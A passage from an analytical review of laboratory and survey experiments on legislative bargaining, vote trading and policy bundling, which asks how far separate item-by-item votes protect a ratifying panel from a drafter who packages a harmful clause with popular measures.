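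A selfish proposer had good reason to demand less. In an experienced group, a demand for $20 that passes one time in three, and otherwise leaves the proposer with an expected $10, is worth a little over $13. An even split with one partner almost always passed and was worth nearly $15. Frechette and colleagues likewise find that proposers' actual offers were close to the most profitable ones. An adversarial drafter would face the same refusals.

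Other experiments show the same pattern. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that proposers regularly get more than other members but less than predicted, even after playing many times.

If members treated harmful clauses in the same way, refusals could protect them quite well. Suppose members 1–3 of the five-member panel each insisted on keeping at least half of the 4 that A and B are worth to them. The drafter could then include an H that takes at most 2 from each member, instead of 4. At that limit, the panel would gain 4 in total compared with passing nothing, so no package of H, A and B could do net harm by the payoff standard. Separate votes would still give the panel 14, which is 10 more.

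Members might not be so firm, though. Frechette and colleagues think partners turned down small shares because they had a more natural division in mind. When the sum is $30, half is an obvious share to ask for. A package that joins a new library to a waste-water permit has no obvious halfway point, and the panel may not know what the permit is worth to the drafter.

#### Worse defaults

Another version of the experiment made a no vote more costly by removing half of the remaining money after each rejection. A partner should then have settled for $5 and the proposer should have kept $25. Frechette and colleagues found that behaviour moved in this direction, but much less than predicted. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that in committees where one member had a veto, the others also settled for less when delay cost more. A threat to withdraw popular measures after a no vote therefore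 probably works, but it may gain the drafter less than the calculations in the previous section suggest.

How an experimenter presents the default can also matter. The survey cites a study by Breitmoser and Tan in which some groups could keep bargaining after a rejection, while others received a fixed payment equal to what further bargaining was worth. Members who cared only about their own earnings should have behaved identically in both games, but the results differed substantially. Replacing "the library may come back next year" with a sum of money may therefore change how people vote.

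#### Talking before the vote

Discussion seems to have helped members resist the setter in Eavey and Miller's committees, but it can also help the proposer. The survey describes Agranov and Tergiman's five-member committees, whose members could message anyone they liked before the proposal. Under majority rule, proposers took significantly more money than they did without messages. Members who feared being left out privately told the proposer the amount they would accept, and the proposer took the cheapest offers.

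When proposals needed unanimous approval, members mostly wrote to the whole group, often about fairness, and the divisions became more equal. A proposer who needs every vote can't play the members off against one another.

Private messages of this kind would help an adversarial drafter. Under majority rule, the drafter could learn from them which members to satisfy and the least each would accept. A panel whose members negotiate with the drafter separately could lose much of the protection it gets from refusing offers.

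### Harm to someone without a vote

In all these cases, the people who refused were protecting their own earnings and showed much less concern for others. In the experiment by Frechette and colleagues, 69 percent of proposals by inexperienced participants and 85 percent of those by experienced ones gave one member nothing. Their analysis found that a member's own share strongly affected how that member voted, while whether someone else received nothing had no statistically detectable effect.

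The excluded members could at least vote, and might have done better in another round. *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1998) studies a game that includes a player who has no vote. One participant proposes how to divide a sum among all three players, and a second, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. The third player is passive. If the responder rejects the proposal, all three get nothing. Güth and van Damme varied whether the responder saw the whole division, only her own share, or only the passive player's share.

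Responders rejected low offers to themselves but not low offers to the passive player. Proposers appear to have been generous to the responder because they feared rejection, and they had no such reason to be generous to the passive player. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, which reviews this line of work, reports that passive players mostly receive comparatively little.

Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008), in *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, ran a later version with participants from one or several subject pools, in which only the proposer knew how much money there was. Their results agree with several established findings about such games, which they attribute mainly to strategic play and concern for others. The passive player can therefore do poorly even when some participants care about others.

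These games also differ from panel votes in how a rejection affects outsiders. A responder who rejects a stingy proposal leaves the passive player with nothing instead of a little, so her only reason to reject it on that player's behalf would be to punish the proposer. A town council that votes down a waste-water permit helps the people downstream by keeping their water clean. The games may therefore understate people's willingness to protect outsiders. A fairer test would give the passive player some money at the start, which the proposal would take away and a rejection would preserve.

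The first experiment partly fills this gap, since a no vote there gave the excluded member another chance. But it also put the voter at risk of being left out next time. Together, the results suggest that members will give up little to protect someone else. By the outsider standard, even a modest companion measure might then be enough to get a harmful clause accepted. If a council member would sacrifice only 1 to keep the neighbouring town's water clean, a popular measure worth 2 to her could win her vote for any amount of pollution.

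### Offers that combine a policy with money

In most of these experiments, committees divide a sum of money or choose a single policy, so the drafter has no separate measures to package. *Majoritarian Bargaining over Budgetary Divisions and Policy* (Baranski, Haas and Morton, 2020) comes closer to a package. Its three-person committees divided $10 and at the same time chose which of three real interest groups, with different political positions, would receive a $100 donation. If the proposal failed, nobody received the $10 and a predetermined group received the donation.

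Before seeing the proposal, each member stated the smallest amount of money she would accept with each of the three donations. These answers show how much money a member would give up for a popular measure, in this case a donation to her favourite group. Members accepted less money when their favourite group was included. Their minimum demands were also lower than in committees that had only money to divide.

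Proposers didn't take full advantage of this. They gave away more money than the model predicts and gained few votes for it. A more ruthless proposer could apparently have kept more without much risk, unlike in the $30 experiment. The student proposers' restraint is therefore a poor guide to what an adversarial drafter could get.

Baranski and colleagues also tested whether induced preferences produce the same behaviour. They replaced the interest groups with possible sites for a fictitious facility, such as a bus stop, and set payments to match the preferences earlier participants had shown. Members became less willing to compromise on the policy, and more proposals failed. Committees that vote on artificial measures may therefore be harder to win over with a package than people who vote on things they care about.

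## Laboratory committees voting on packages, single bills and traded votes

Experiments suggest that voting on each item separately gives a panel less protection against a harmful package than one might expect, because members can trade votes across the items and in effect put the package back together.

### A package or three separate bills

Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), in *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, come closest to comparing the two formats directly. They put 219 participants at the University of Konstanz into committees of three, and each committee decided on three bills. Every bill gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two. Each bill was therefore harmful by the majority standard, although it raised the committee's total payoff by 2 points.

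About half of the participants sat on committees that first considered all three bills as a package, which gave each member a net gain of 2 points. The committee needed unanimity to put the package to a vote, so any member could block it. Once it reached a vote, two votes were enough to pass it. If someone blocked it, the committee voted on the bills one at a time by simple majority, in a random order that members had known from the start. The other committees voted only on separate bills.

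Members saw who had voted for each bill when ballots were open, but only whether it had passed when ballots were secret. Participants played 12 rounds with new partners each round and could not communicate, so they could not agree on a trade in advance or build a reputation.

If members cared only about their own points, every separate bill would fail. The last bill would get one vote, because its supporter would have no later vote to trade for help. Knowing this, nobody would help with the earlier bills either. Such members would therefore accept the package, since 2 points are better than none. In practice, many refused it, and many voted for separate bills that cost them points.

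| | Package rejected | Members who voted for an earlier bill at their own expense | Members who voted for a later bill after their own had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package first, open ballot | 63% | 66% | 25% |
| Package first, secret ballot | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| Separate bills only, open ballot | – | 75% | 30% |
| Separate bills only, secret ballot | – | 41% | 24% |

With open ballots, most refusals of the package came from the member whose bill was first in the order. These members refused the package 47 percent of the time, and the others about 16 percent. They seem to have learned that refusing earned them more points, because their refusal rate rose from about 20 percent in the early rounds to about 70 percent in the late ones. After a refusal they gained 3.5 points on average instead of 2. The member whose bill came second gained only 1.4, and the member whose bill came last lost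 1.7. With secret ballots, members with the first bill gained nothing by refusing, and they refused only 25 percent of the time.

A rough measure of the bundling effect is the package's pass rate minus the pass rate of single bills in committees that never saw a package. With open ballots, the package passed 37 percent of the time and single bills 58 percent, a difference of about −21 percentage points. With secret ballots, the package passed 52 percent of the time and single bills 38 percent, a difference of about +14 points.

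The negative figure probably reflects the voting rule more than packaging, because the package needed the consent of all three members and a separate bill needed only two votes. If two votes had been enough for the package, and members had voted on it just as they did, independently of one another, it would have passed about 85 percent of the time with open ballots and 88 percent with secret ones. The bundling effect would then have been more than 25 points with open ballots and about 50 points with secret ones. This is only a rough correction, since members who can't block a package alone may vote differently. Because the result depends so much on the rule, a direct experiment should use the same rule for both formats.

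The package was also good for everyone. Members who accepted it were exchanging favours of equal value, as Gilbert's three logrollers do, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have accepted a package that left the committee worse off.

### Open ballots and the order of the bills

Members who voted for a bill they disliked were mostly hoping that its beneficiary would return the favour. This is risky because the beneficiary can take the points and vote against every other bill. Open ballots make repayment more likely because the beneficiary can see whom to repay. In the committees that voted only on separate bills in random order, the member with the second bill gained an average of 1.15 points by supporting the first bill when ballots were open, but lost an average of 0.31 points by doing so when they were secret.

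These averages come from a companion experiment in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020), which used the same three bills but no package. In half of the treatments, one member chaired all 12 rounds and decided the order of the bills. In the others, a computer set the order at random. The table gives the share of opponents who voted for each bill and the average number of bills that passed.

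| | First bill | Second bill | Third bill | Bills passed, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, secret ballot | 35% | 22% | 10% | 1.14 |
| Chair's order, secret ballot | 45% | 32% | 20% | 1.53 |
| Random order, open ballot | 67% | 40% | 15% | 1.75 |
| Chair's order, open ballot | 75% | 51% | 28% | 2.16 |

Two out of three members stood to lose from each of these bills, and no drafter had packaged them, yet between 38 and 72 percent passed. About 31 percent of the committees with secret ballots passed no bills, compared with 3 percent of those with open ballots. But even the committees with secret ballots and a random order passed more than a third of their bills.

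Chairs put their own bill first 61 percent of the time and last only 8 percent of the time. With secret ballots, the member whose bill came last supported the first bill 48 percent of the time if it belonged to another ordinary member, but only 19 percent of the time if it belonged to the chair. Chairs still profited from putting their own bill first, and they did it more often as the rounds went on. A drafter who must offer bills separately can therefore still gain by choosing their order. Committees with a chair also passed more bills overall, though the increase was statistically significant only when the chair put his or her own bill second.

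Secret voting would make it harder for panel members to trade votes, but it would also stop constituents from seeing how their representatives voted, so by the outsider standard it could easily do more harm than good. The experiment could not measure this effect because it had no constituents. Fischbacher and Schudy suggest studying members who want to be re-elected and outsiders who can react to the committee's decisions.

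Members also knew exactly what every bill was worth to everyone else. Fischbacher and Schudy mention an earlier experiment by Alessandra Casella in which preferences were private and ballots secret. The chairs used the order of the bills to signal their own priorities, and there was little room for trading. A real panel probably falls between the two. A drafter who can estimate the members' priorities could make trading easier by pointing out which members might want to trade with each other.

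### Trades that leave the committee worse off

Every bill in these experiments raised the total payoff, so the committees did better by trading than they would have by voting everything down. Charroin and Vanberg (2024) also study harmful trades in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, and give an example with three members and three projects.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
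|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | −4 | −4 | 2 | −6 |
| Project B | 5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Project C | −4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If everyone votes sincerely on each project, only C passes, and the total payoff is 3. But member 1 wants B and member 3 wants A, so they can agree to support both. Each gains 1 from the deal, while member 2 loses 6. All three projects then pass, and the total payoff falls to −1. Project A has passed in an item-by-item vote even though it is harmful by both the majority standard and the payoff standard.

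Charroin and Vanberg recruited 144 participants in Heidelberg to find out whether people make such deals. Groups of three had three minutes to vote on three projects. They could chat and see one another's provisional votes, but promises were not binding. Half of the participants voted by majority rule and half by unanimity, and each played 18 rounds with changing partners.

Under majority rule, members voted yes on 34 percent of the projects they opposed. The researchers also used a computer to predict which trades would occur if members accepted every deal that benefited the trading partners. About 45 percent of the predicted trades took place when they would raise the group's total payoff, but only 22 percent took place when they would lower it.

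Charroin and Vanberg suggest that participants were reluctant to harm the third member, but participants may simply have been less interested in small gains. Trades that were better for the group also tended to be better for the partners. When the researchers accounted for both, only the partners' gains had a statistically detectable effect on whether a trade took place. If small gains explain the participants' reluctance, a drafter could overcome it by offering the partners more.

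Projects that lowered the total payoff passed 36 percent of the time under majority rule, compared with a computer prediction of 67 percent. Not all of these projects passed because of vote trading, since a majority can support a project that lowers the total.

#### Keeping promises

Some deals failed because people broke their word. In one of the games played under unanimity, a deal required two members each to vote for a project they disliked. One did so 67 percent of the time and the other 58 percent, but they did so together only half of the time. Participants complained about betrayal in the chat, and some changed their votes in the last seconds of a round.

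Members of a real panel usually meet again, so they have more reason to keep a promise than strangers in a laboratory. Charroin and Vanberg cite a theoretical model by Macé and Treibich in which a committee that votes repeatedly on single projects can keep exchanging favours without explicit deals. In that model, members support projects that benefit the group as a whole. The same cooperation could presumably also support deals at someone else's expense.

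In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) ruled out broken promises by letting members of five-person committees trade the ballots themselves. A member could give another member her vote on one issue in return for a vote on a different issue. After trading, the committee voted on each issue separately, and some members held several votes on one issue and none on another.

In each of Casella and Palfrey's three treatments, trading ended at least two-thirds of the time at a point where no two members could both gain from another trade. Casella and Palfrey had also predicted that each trade would immediately benefit both partners, but many trades did not. Participants often collected extra votes on the issues they cared about most, even when this didn't change the result.

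An adversarial drafter might find this habit useful. A member who cares a great deal about the harmful clause and very little about anything else can trade away every other vote for votes on the clause. Trading then gives control of the clause to the member who wants it most, even if the others together lose more than that member gains.

Enforceable deals can even hurt the people who make them. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams pointed out that each trade may benefit its two partners but harm the other members more than it helps the partners. A series of such trades can then leave everyone worse off than if nobody had traded. Câmara and Eguia's sliced bills hurt every voter in the same way.

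McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980), in *Vote trading*, looked for this paradox in committees of three and five people. In nine of 18 trials with binding commitments, members first traded votes to reach an outcome that was worse for at least one of them, and better for none, than some available alternative. In five of those nine, they later replaced it with an outcome that had no such alternative. McKelvey and Ordeshook found little sign of the paradox without binding commitments. Eighteen trials is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that panels may sometimes avoid harmful trades because deals are hard to enforce.

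### When no member wants the clause

In all of these experiments, at least one committee member wanted each item and so had a reason to trade votes for it. A drafter without a vote has nothing to trade. In the earlier five-member example, clause H takes 3 points from every member. No member would give up anything to help it pass, so it would fail an item-by-item vote even if members traded votes freely.

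Even some clauses that members want would fail, such as B in Gilbert's example of a rider. The three legislators who want B can't trade their votes on A for votes on B, because the other seven can pass A without them.

Item-by-item voting is therefore a good defence against a clause that has no supporters on the panel, or whose supporters have nothing to trade, but a poor one against a clause that can become part of a logroll. An adversarial drafter could respond by giving one member a reason to want H and two others something they would trade their votes for.

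Suppose the drafter adds to H a benefit worth 8 to member 1, so that she now gains 5 from H and everyone else still loses 3. The drafter also proposes K, from which member 2 gains 6 and everyone else loses 1, and L, from which member 3 gains 6 and everyone else loses 1.

| | H | K | L | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Member 2 | −3 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| Member 3 | −3 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
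| Members 4–5, each | −3 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| All five added up | −7 | 2 | 2 | −3 |

Each item would fail 1–4 if members voted sincerely. But if members 1, 2 and 3 support one another, all three pass 3–2, and the panel loses 3 in total.

The drafter would want the panel to vote on H first. Members 2 and 3 would then have to support it before knowing whether member 1 would keep her side of the bargain. If she didn't, K and L might fail, but the drafter would already have H. Fischbacher and Schudy's results suggest that this could work. With open ballots and a random order, 67 percent of opponents voted for the first bill. Its beneficiary then returned the favor to the member with the second bill only 39 percent of the time, and to the member with the third 25 percent of the time. Those who had supported the first bill still came out ahead on average, partly because they also helped each other,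 so they had reason to keep supporting first bills.

This plan is harder to carry out than a package vote. The drafter needs three separate items instead of one, must know what at least three members want, and must rely on them to see the opportunity. So separate votes would still reduce the number of harmful clauses that pass, even if they don't stop all of them.

### What it costs to win a member over

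Christiansen, Georganas and Kagel (2013), in *Coalition Formation in a Legislative Voting Game*, measured how far a policy moves when proposers can add private benefits to it. Their three-member committees chose where to put a bus stop on a line from 0 to 100. The members preferred locations 0, 33 and 100, and lost 1, 3 and 6 points respectively for each unit of distance between the stop and their preferred location. The proposing and voting rules were the same as in Frechette and colleagues' $30 experiment.

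In some sessions, a proposal contained only a location. In others, it also divided 100 points of private benefits among the members. Political scientists call such benefits pork when legislators obtain them for their districts. The sessions without private benefits had 42 participants, and those with them had 39. The results are from rounds 7 to 15, when participants had some experience.

The average location was 38.8 without private benefits, fairly close to the 33 that the middle member wanted, and 49.8 with private benefits. Committees accepted 63 percent of first proposals without private benefits and 77 percent with them.

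The outcomes that the member at 100 could obtain changed much more than the average outcome did. When that member's proposals passed, their average location was 61.5 without private benefits and 88.2 with them. The member's proposals also passed more often with private benefits, 61 percent of the time instead of 38 percent, although the member asked for more.

| Average points when the proposal of the member at 100 passed | Without private benefits | With private benefits |
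|---|---|---|
| Member at 0 | 539 | 583 |
| Member at 33 | 515 | 456 |
| Member at 100 | 369 | 537 |

The member at 100 usually made a deal with the member at 0, who lived furthest away but minded the distance least. On average, the member at 0 received 71 of the 100 points, which more than made up for the roughly 27 points that member lost when the stop moved from 61.5 to 88.2. The member at 33 objected more strongly and would have needed more points to agree. Similarly, an adversarial drafter would look for the members who care least about the harmful clause, who may not be the ones closest to supporting it.

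These deals were not harmful by the payoff standard. The committee's total payoff rose by 133, from 1,350 to 1,483, for 100 points of private benefits. But the gain depended on the payments the experimenters had chosen. For every unit the stop moved from 33 toward 100, the member at 100 gained 6 and the other two together lost 4.

If the member at 100 had gained only 3 per unit, the same move would have lowered the total, but the member at 0 would have faced the same offer and probably accepted it. Christiansen and colleagues found that the members at 0 and 33 voted according to their own payoffs, with no clear effect of others' payoffs. These committees seem to have approved good deals because the available deals happened to be good, not because members were protecting the group.

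Proposers asked for different locations when they had benefits to offer, so these figures don't isolate the effect of bundling. An experimenter would have to put the same location to a vote with and without the benefits to measure that effect.

### More items and a stricter voting rule

Panel members have more opportunities to trade votes when they vote on many items. Charroin and Vanberg simulated the consequences by generating 10,000 random sets of payoffs for each combination of committee size and number of projects. The simulated members made whatever deal benefited them most at the time, ignored the effects on everyone else and always kept their promises. The table gives average payoffs, where 1 is the payoff under unanimity without trading.

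| | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, no trading | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Three members, trading on 3 projects | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| Three members, trading on 18 projects | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| Five members, no trading | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Five members, trading on 9 projects | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| Five members, trading on 18 projects | 2.98 | 4.84 |

Without vote trading, majority rule does much better than unanimity, because unanimity blocks almost everything. With trading, unanimity does better once there are at least nine projects for three members, or 12 for five. Each additional project gives some members another chance to benefit at the expense of others under majority rule, whereas a deal under unanimity needs everyone's support, so more projects mean more ways to compensate those who would lose.

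The simulated payoffs were random, whereas an adversarial drafter would choose items for their effect. Majority rule should look worse with such a drafter, who could include projects that allow damaging trades. But the simulated members were more ruthless and more reliable than the laboratory participants. The experiment used only three projects, so it could not test whether the order reverses with real people.

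With those three projects, neither rule was clearly better. Groups under unanimity more often reached outcomes that left everyone better off than passing nothing, while groups under majority rule more often reached the highest possible total. Groups under unanimity passed nothing in 24 percent of cases.

Even under unanimity, projects that lowered the total payoff passed 22 percent of the time, usually because members who lost from one project could gain from another. A harmful clause can therefore pass under a unanimity rule if the drafter compensates every panel member who would lose from it, even if people outside the panel go uncompensated.

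The rule also lets a single member hold out for something better, as happened to Fischbacher and Schudy's package with open ballots. It would have given each committee 6 points in total, but someone blocked it in 158 of 252 cases, and the separate votes that followed produced only about 3 points on average.

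## Survey experiments that add popular measures to unpopular ones

In laboratory committees, experimenters set the value of a provision by how much they pay participants for it. Survey researchers instead ask about measures on which people already have opinions, such as fuel taxes or affordable housing, and compare support for a measure alone with support for a package that contains it. Their results are the closest existing estimates of the bundling effect, although respondents answer as individuals and their answers have no consequences.

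In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign each respondent to see either a single proposal or a package. The two groups should therefore be alike on average in their politics, age and everything else. If their support differs by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from what they saw.

A conjoint experiment varies many features of a proposal at once. Each respondent sees two proposals side by side, with randomly chosen features, and says which one she prefers. From thousands of these choices, researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick a proposal. The method is efficient, but a ratifying panel chooses between a package and the default rather than between two packages.

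### Two bills that cancel each other's losses

People tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. A widely used estimate is that losses count 2.25 times as much. In *Policy bundling to overcome loss aversion*, Milkman, Mazza and colleagues (2012) argue that voters therefore reject many bills that would do more good than harm, and that the right kind of package can prevent this.

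They give the example of a legislature in a recession. One bill would spend $10 million to create 100 jobs, and another would cut 90 jobs to save $12 million. To a voter who values a job at $110,000, the first bill is worth $1 million and the second $2.1 million. But if she weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the bills feel like losses of $11.5 million and $10.3 million, and she rejects both. Together, the bills save $2 million and add 10 jobs. If she looks only at these totals, she sees no loss in money or jobs and values the package at $3.1 million.

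Milkman and colleagues tested this idea on 168 people in a university laboratory, using four pairs of hypothetical bills. In one pair, the first bill would create parks that preserved 60,000 acres of forest in one community, but would eliminate 100 jobs. The second would open 50,000 acres of protected forest in another community to logging and create 125 jobs. The other pairs involved traffic delays and minor collisions, blackouts and health complaints, and playgrounds and disease-carrying rodents. For each pair, participants saw either one bill alone or both as parts A and B of a single law.

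In all four pairs, the combined law got more yes votes than either bill alone. Across the pairs, the odds of a yes vote were about 4.6 times as high for a combined law as for a single bill.

People might have supported the combined law because they liked one part more than they disliked the other, as Gilbert's seven legislators do. To check this, Milkman and colleagues asked how many hours participants wanted their legislator to spend working for or against each proposal, with hours against counted as negative. If people were only weighing one part against the other, the hours for the combined law should equal the sum of the hours for its parts. In the forest pair, the averages were 1 hour for the park bill and −31 for the logging bill, which add up to −30, but the average for the combined law was +24. The other three pairs showed the same pattern. However, answers varied enormously and each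 average came from only 34 to 64 people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

In a second study, 314 people considered the forest bills and then explained their votes in writing.

| | Park bill alone | Logging bill alone | Both as one law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for it | 56% | 45% | 87% |
| Mentioned losses | 66% | 56% | 31% |
| Mentioned gains | 44% | 62% | 86% |

People who saw the combined law wrote less about losses and more about gains when explaining their votes, as the theory predicts. The explanations are weaker evidence than the votes because the two assistants who classified them agreed only about three-quarters of the time, and because participants wrote them after deciding. Some may have mentioned gains to justify a vote cast for other reasons.

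The logging bill would have failed alone, which makes it harmful by the majority standard, and packaging raised its support by 42 percentage points. But an adversarial drafter shouldn't expect the same result, because the 87 percent who voted for this package had good reason to. The park bill saves more forest than the logging bill destroys, and the logging bill creates more jobs than the park bill eliminates, so together they leave the two communities 10,000 acres and 25 jobs better off.

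This method would work much less well for a package that does net damage. Combining losses with gains of the same kind can stop a voter from exaggerating a loss, but it can't make her see a net loss as a gain. Suppose one clause eliminates 100 jobs and another creates 90. A voter who looks at the total sees a loss of 10 jobs, which bothers her less than a loss of 100 would, but she still has no reason to accept it.

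The drafter might do better if the losses and gains fall on different people. In a third study, with 87 participants, one bill saved $35 million by cutting restaurant inspections and was expected to cause 20 deaths. The other spent $33 million on flu shots and prevented 22 deaths. The combined law was again more popular than either bill alone, even though the flu shots would save different people from those who would die of food poisoning. The same was true of two other pairs of bills. Milkman and colleagues warn that packaging could win support for policies that together kill 90 people to save 100, and that this might not be good for society.

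#### Seeing both bills but voting separately

Milkman and colleagues ran one more test, with the pair of bills about blackouts and health complaints. Some participants voted on one bill alone, some voted on the combined law, and others saw both bills together but voted on each separately. Average support was 36 percent for a bill seen alone, 49 percent for a bill seen next to its partner, and 53 percent for the combined law.

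Of the 17-point increase, 13 points therefore came from seeing the bills together. The other four points were not statistically significant. If this holds for other packages, an item-by-item vote may remove only a small part of the bundling effect when members read all the items together. To measure the whole effect, researchers would need a group that sees the harmful clause alone.

There is less reason to expect this from an added measure that doesn't offset the clause's losses. For example, adding a new library to a proposal that pollutes a river wouldn't reduce the pollution a voter has to accept. Milkman and colleagues suggest testing bills with entirely different costs and benefits, but did not do so. They also concede that people may simply find a law with two parts more attractive than a law with one.

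### Popular measures attached to costly ones

Research on climate policy comes closer to what an adversarial drafter would do, because it tests packages of costly and popular measures. *Can policy-packaging increase public support for costly policies?* (Wicki, Huber and Bernauer, 2019) reports a choice experiment on vehicle emissions with 2,034 Swiss citizens. Packages attracted more support when they included measures to soften the effects of the main ones.

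The respondents also preferred direct regulation to market-based measures. Wicki and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that the costs of regulation are harder to see. If that is the reason, a drafter could make a harmful clause more acceptable without adding a popular measure, by writing the clause in a form that hides its costs.

*The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) compared single measures with packages in a survey of 9,115 people in Germany and the United States. The measures were meant to reduce either meat consumption or driving, and included taxes, restrictions on consumers, emission standards for producers, and subsidies for cleaner products. Everyone first chose between proposals that each contained one measure. A random third of them then chose between packages that could contain all four.

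| Effect of a high tax on the chance that people choose a proposal | Tax proposed alone | Tax in a package |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −15.0 points | −8.9 points |
| United States | −27.2 points | −18.2 points |

Combining a high tax with other measures in a package reduced the support lost to the tax by about 40 percent in Germany and a third in the United States. Fesenfeld attributes this to complexity, since people have limited attention and a package gives them more to think about.

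Some of the reduction would occur even if everyone paid full attention. Suppose a respondent dislikes a tax by 3 points and likes a subsidy by 5. If two proposals differ only in the tax, she chooses the one without it. If the proposal with the tax is also the only one with the subsidy, she chooses that proposal, although she dislikes the tax just as much as before. The more features vary, the less often any one of them determines the choice.

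Fesenfeld also found that in complicated packages, the effects of subsidies and producer standards shrank more than those of taxes and restrictions. People thus seem to have kept more of their attention on the parts they disliked, which is less encouraging for a drafter who hopes to distract them.

Even so, popular measures made a large difference. Fesenfeld estimates that 59 percent of Germans would choose a package with a high fuel tax if it also had generous support for cleaner transport, strict standards for car makers and no limits on driving into cities. Without compensating measures, the figure is 30 percent. Respondents had to choose one of two packages, so the average package wins half the time and these percentages are not approval rates. But they show that a drafter who can't remove the tax can still nearly double the package's chance of being chosen by changing the other measures.

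Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested added measures that had less to do with the climate. They asked 2,476 Americans to choose between climate packages with randomly varied social programmes, economic programmes, costs and political sponsors.

| Feature of the package | Change in the chance that people choose it |
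|---|---|
| Affordable housing | +11 points |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 points |
| Free college tuition | +8 points |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 points |
| Job guarantee | +12 points |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 points |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 points |
| Energy bills rise by $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 points |
| Energy bills rise by $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 points |

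These figures show roughly what it takes to offset an unpopular clause. If the effects can be added together, a job guarantee and affordable housing gain 23 points, slightly more than the 21 points lost when energy bills rise by $55 instead of $10. Respondents would then choose the expensive package with both programmes about as often as the cheap package with neither.

Adding health insurance or free tuition raised support for the package among Democrats but lowered it among Republicans, whereas affordable housing and the minimum wage had no clear effect on Republicans. A drafter facing a politically mixed panel would therefore do better to add housing than tuition, even though their overall effects differ by only 3 points.

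### Pairings that lowered support

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, found less encouraging results for supporters of packages. They surveyed 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative. One group rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity requirement. Four other groups rated the same policies with something added. Ratings ran from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support.

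| Added to the climate policies | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure repairs | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 |
| A pause on new federal environmental regulations | −0.08 |

The two additions that lowered support didn't win over the people they might have been expected to please. The pause on regulations lowered support by about 0.12 among liberals and didn't raise it among conservatives. The social justice measures lowered support by about 0.09 among conservatives and didn't significantly raise it among liberals. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the cause may be negativity bias, the tendency to give bad features more weight than good ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

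Whether their results are evidence against a bundling effect depends on which policy the drafter wants to pass. Suppose the drafter wants the pause on regulations and adds a climate policy to attract liberals. The survey shows how much support the climate policy lost by being in the package, but the bundling effect depends on how much support the pause gained.

Respondents who called themselves liberal or very liberal gave the climate policies an average rating of 0.71 alone and 0.59 with the pause, which is still favourable. Marshall and colleagues didn't ask about the pause alone, but polls they collected show that weaker environmental regulation is unpopular and draws most of its support from conservatives. If these liberals would have rated the pause at 0.3 alone, for example, packaging raised its support by 0.29 and lowered support for the climate policies by 0.12.

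An adversarial drafter can accept losing some supporters of the popular measure as long as a majority remains. The same loss would give the climate advocates that Marshall and colleagues had in mind a reason not to make the deal.

### Why popular additions sometimes add nothing

The infrastructure result is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments. Polls show that Americans in both parties like repairing roads and bridges, but adding infrastructure to the package didn't raise support. Every social and economic programme that Bergquist and colleagues tested did raise it.

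One possible explanation is that people average the parts of a package instead of adding them up. Suppose someone values a climate policy at 4 and road repairs at 1. The sum is 5, which is higher than the value of the climate policy alone, but the average is 2.5, which is lower. If people average, a mildly popular addition can lower their rating of a very popular policy.

Averaging doesn't explain the infrastructure result very well, though. Conservatives gave the climate policies an average rating of only 0.44, and the polls suggest that they like infrastructure much more, so averaging should have raised their rating, but it hardly moved. Averaging also matters less in a yes-or-no vote than in a rating. The sum and the average of the same values have the same sign, so a member who compares the package with the default would vote the same way whether they added the values or averaged them.

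The way researchers asked the question may matter more. Someone who strongly supports climate action may give a package the highest rating whether or not it includes affordable housing. If she has to choose between the two versions, she will probably take the one with housing. A conjoint experiment would record this as an effect of housing, even though she would have accepted either package. The same programmes may therefore increase acceptance by less than the 6 to 12 points shown in the table.

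Respondents may also have worried about cost. Bergquist and colleagues stated the cost of every package so that people wouldn't have to guess, whereas Marshall and colleagues left it out. People who read that a climate bill would also rebuild the country's bridges may have expected much higher taxes. In Bergquist and colleagues' experiment, raising annual government spending from $100 billion to $500 billion lowered support by 9 points, about as much as adding a typical social programme raised it.

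The samples differed too. Judging by the number of packages that members of each party evaluated, Bergquist and colleagues had about 1,040 Democrats and 660 Republicans. They adjusted their results for age, race and gender but not for party. Several programmes appealed mainly to Democrats, so the average effect would probably have been smaller in a sample split evenly between liberals and conservatives.

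Explicit party labels seem to explain less. Marshall and colleagues left the labels out and still found that some additions reduced one side's support. Bergquist and colleagues assigned sponsors at random, so the sponsor's party can't account for the Republicans' dislike of free tuition. People can apparently recognise a measure from the other side without being told who proposed it.

#### Related and unrelated companions

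The evidence is mixed on whether a package gains more support when its parts are related. Affordable housing was one of the most effective additions to a climate policy, even though it has little to do with carbon emissions. A pause on environmental regulation, which is closely related to emissions, lowered support the most, perhaps because liberals thought it would undo some of the climate policy's benefits.

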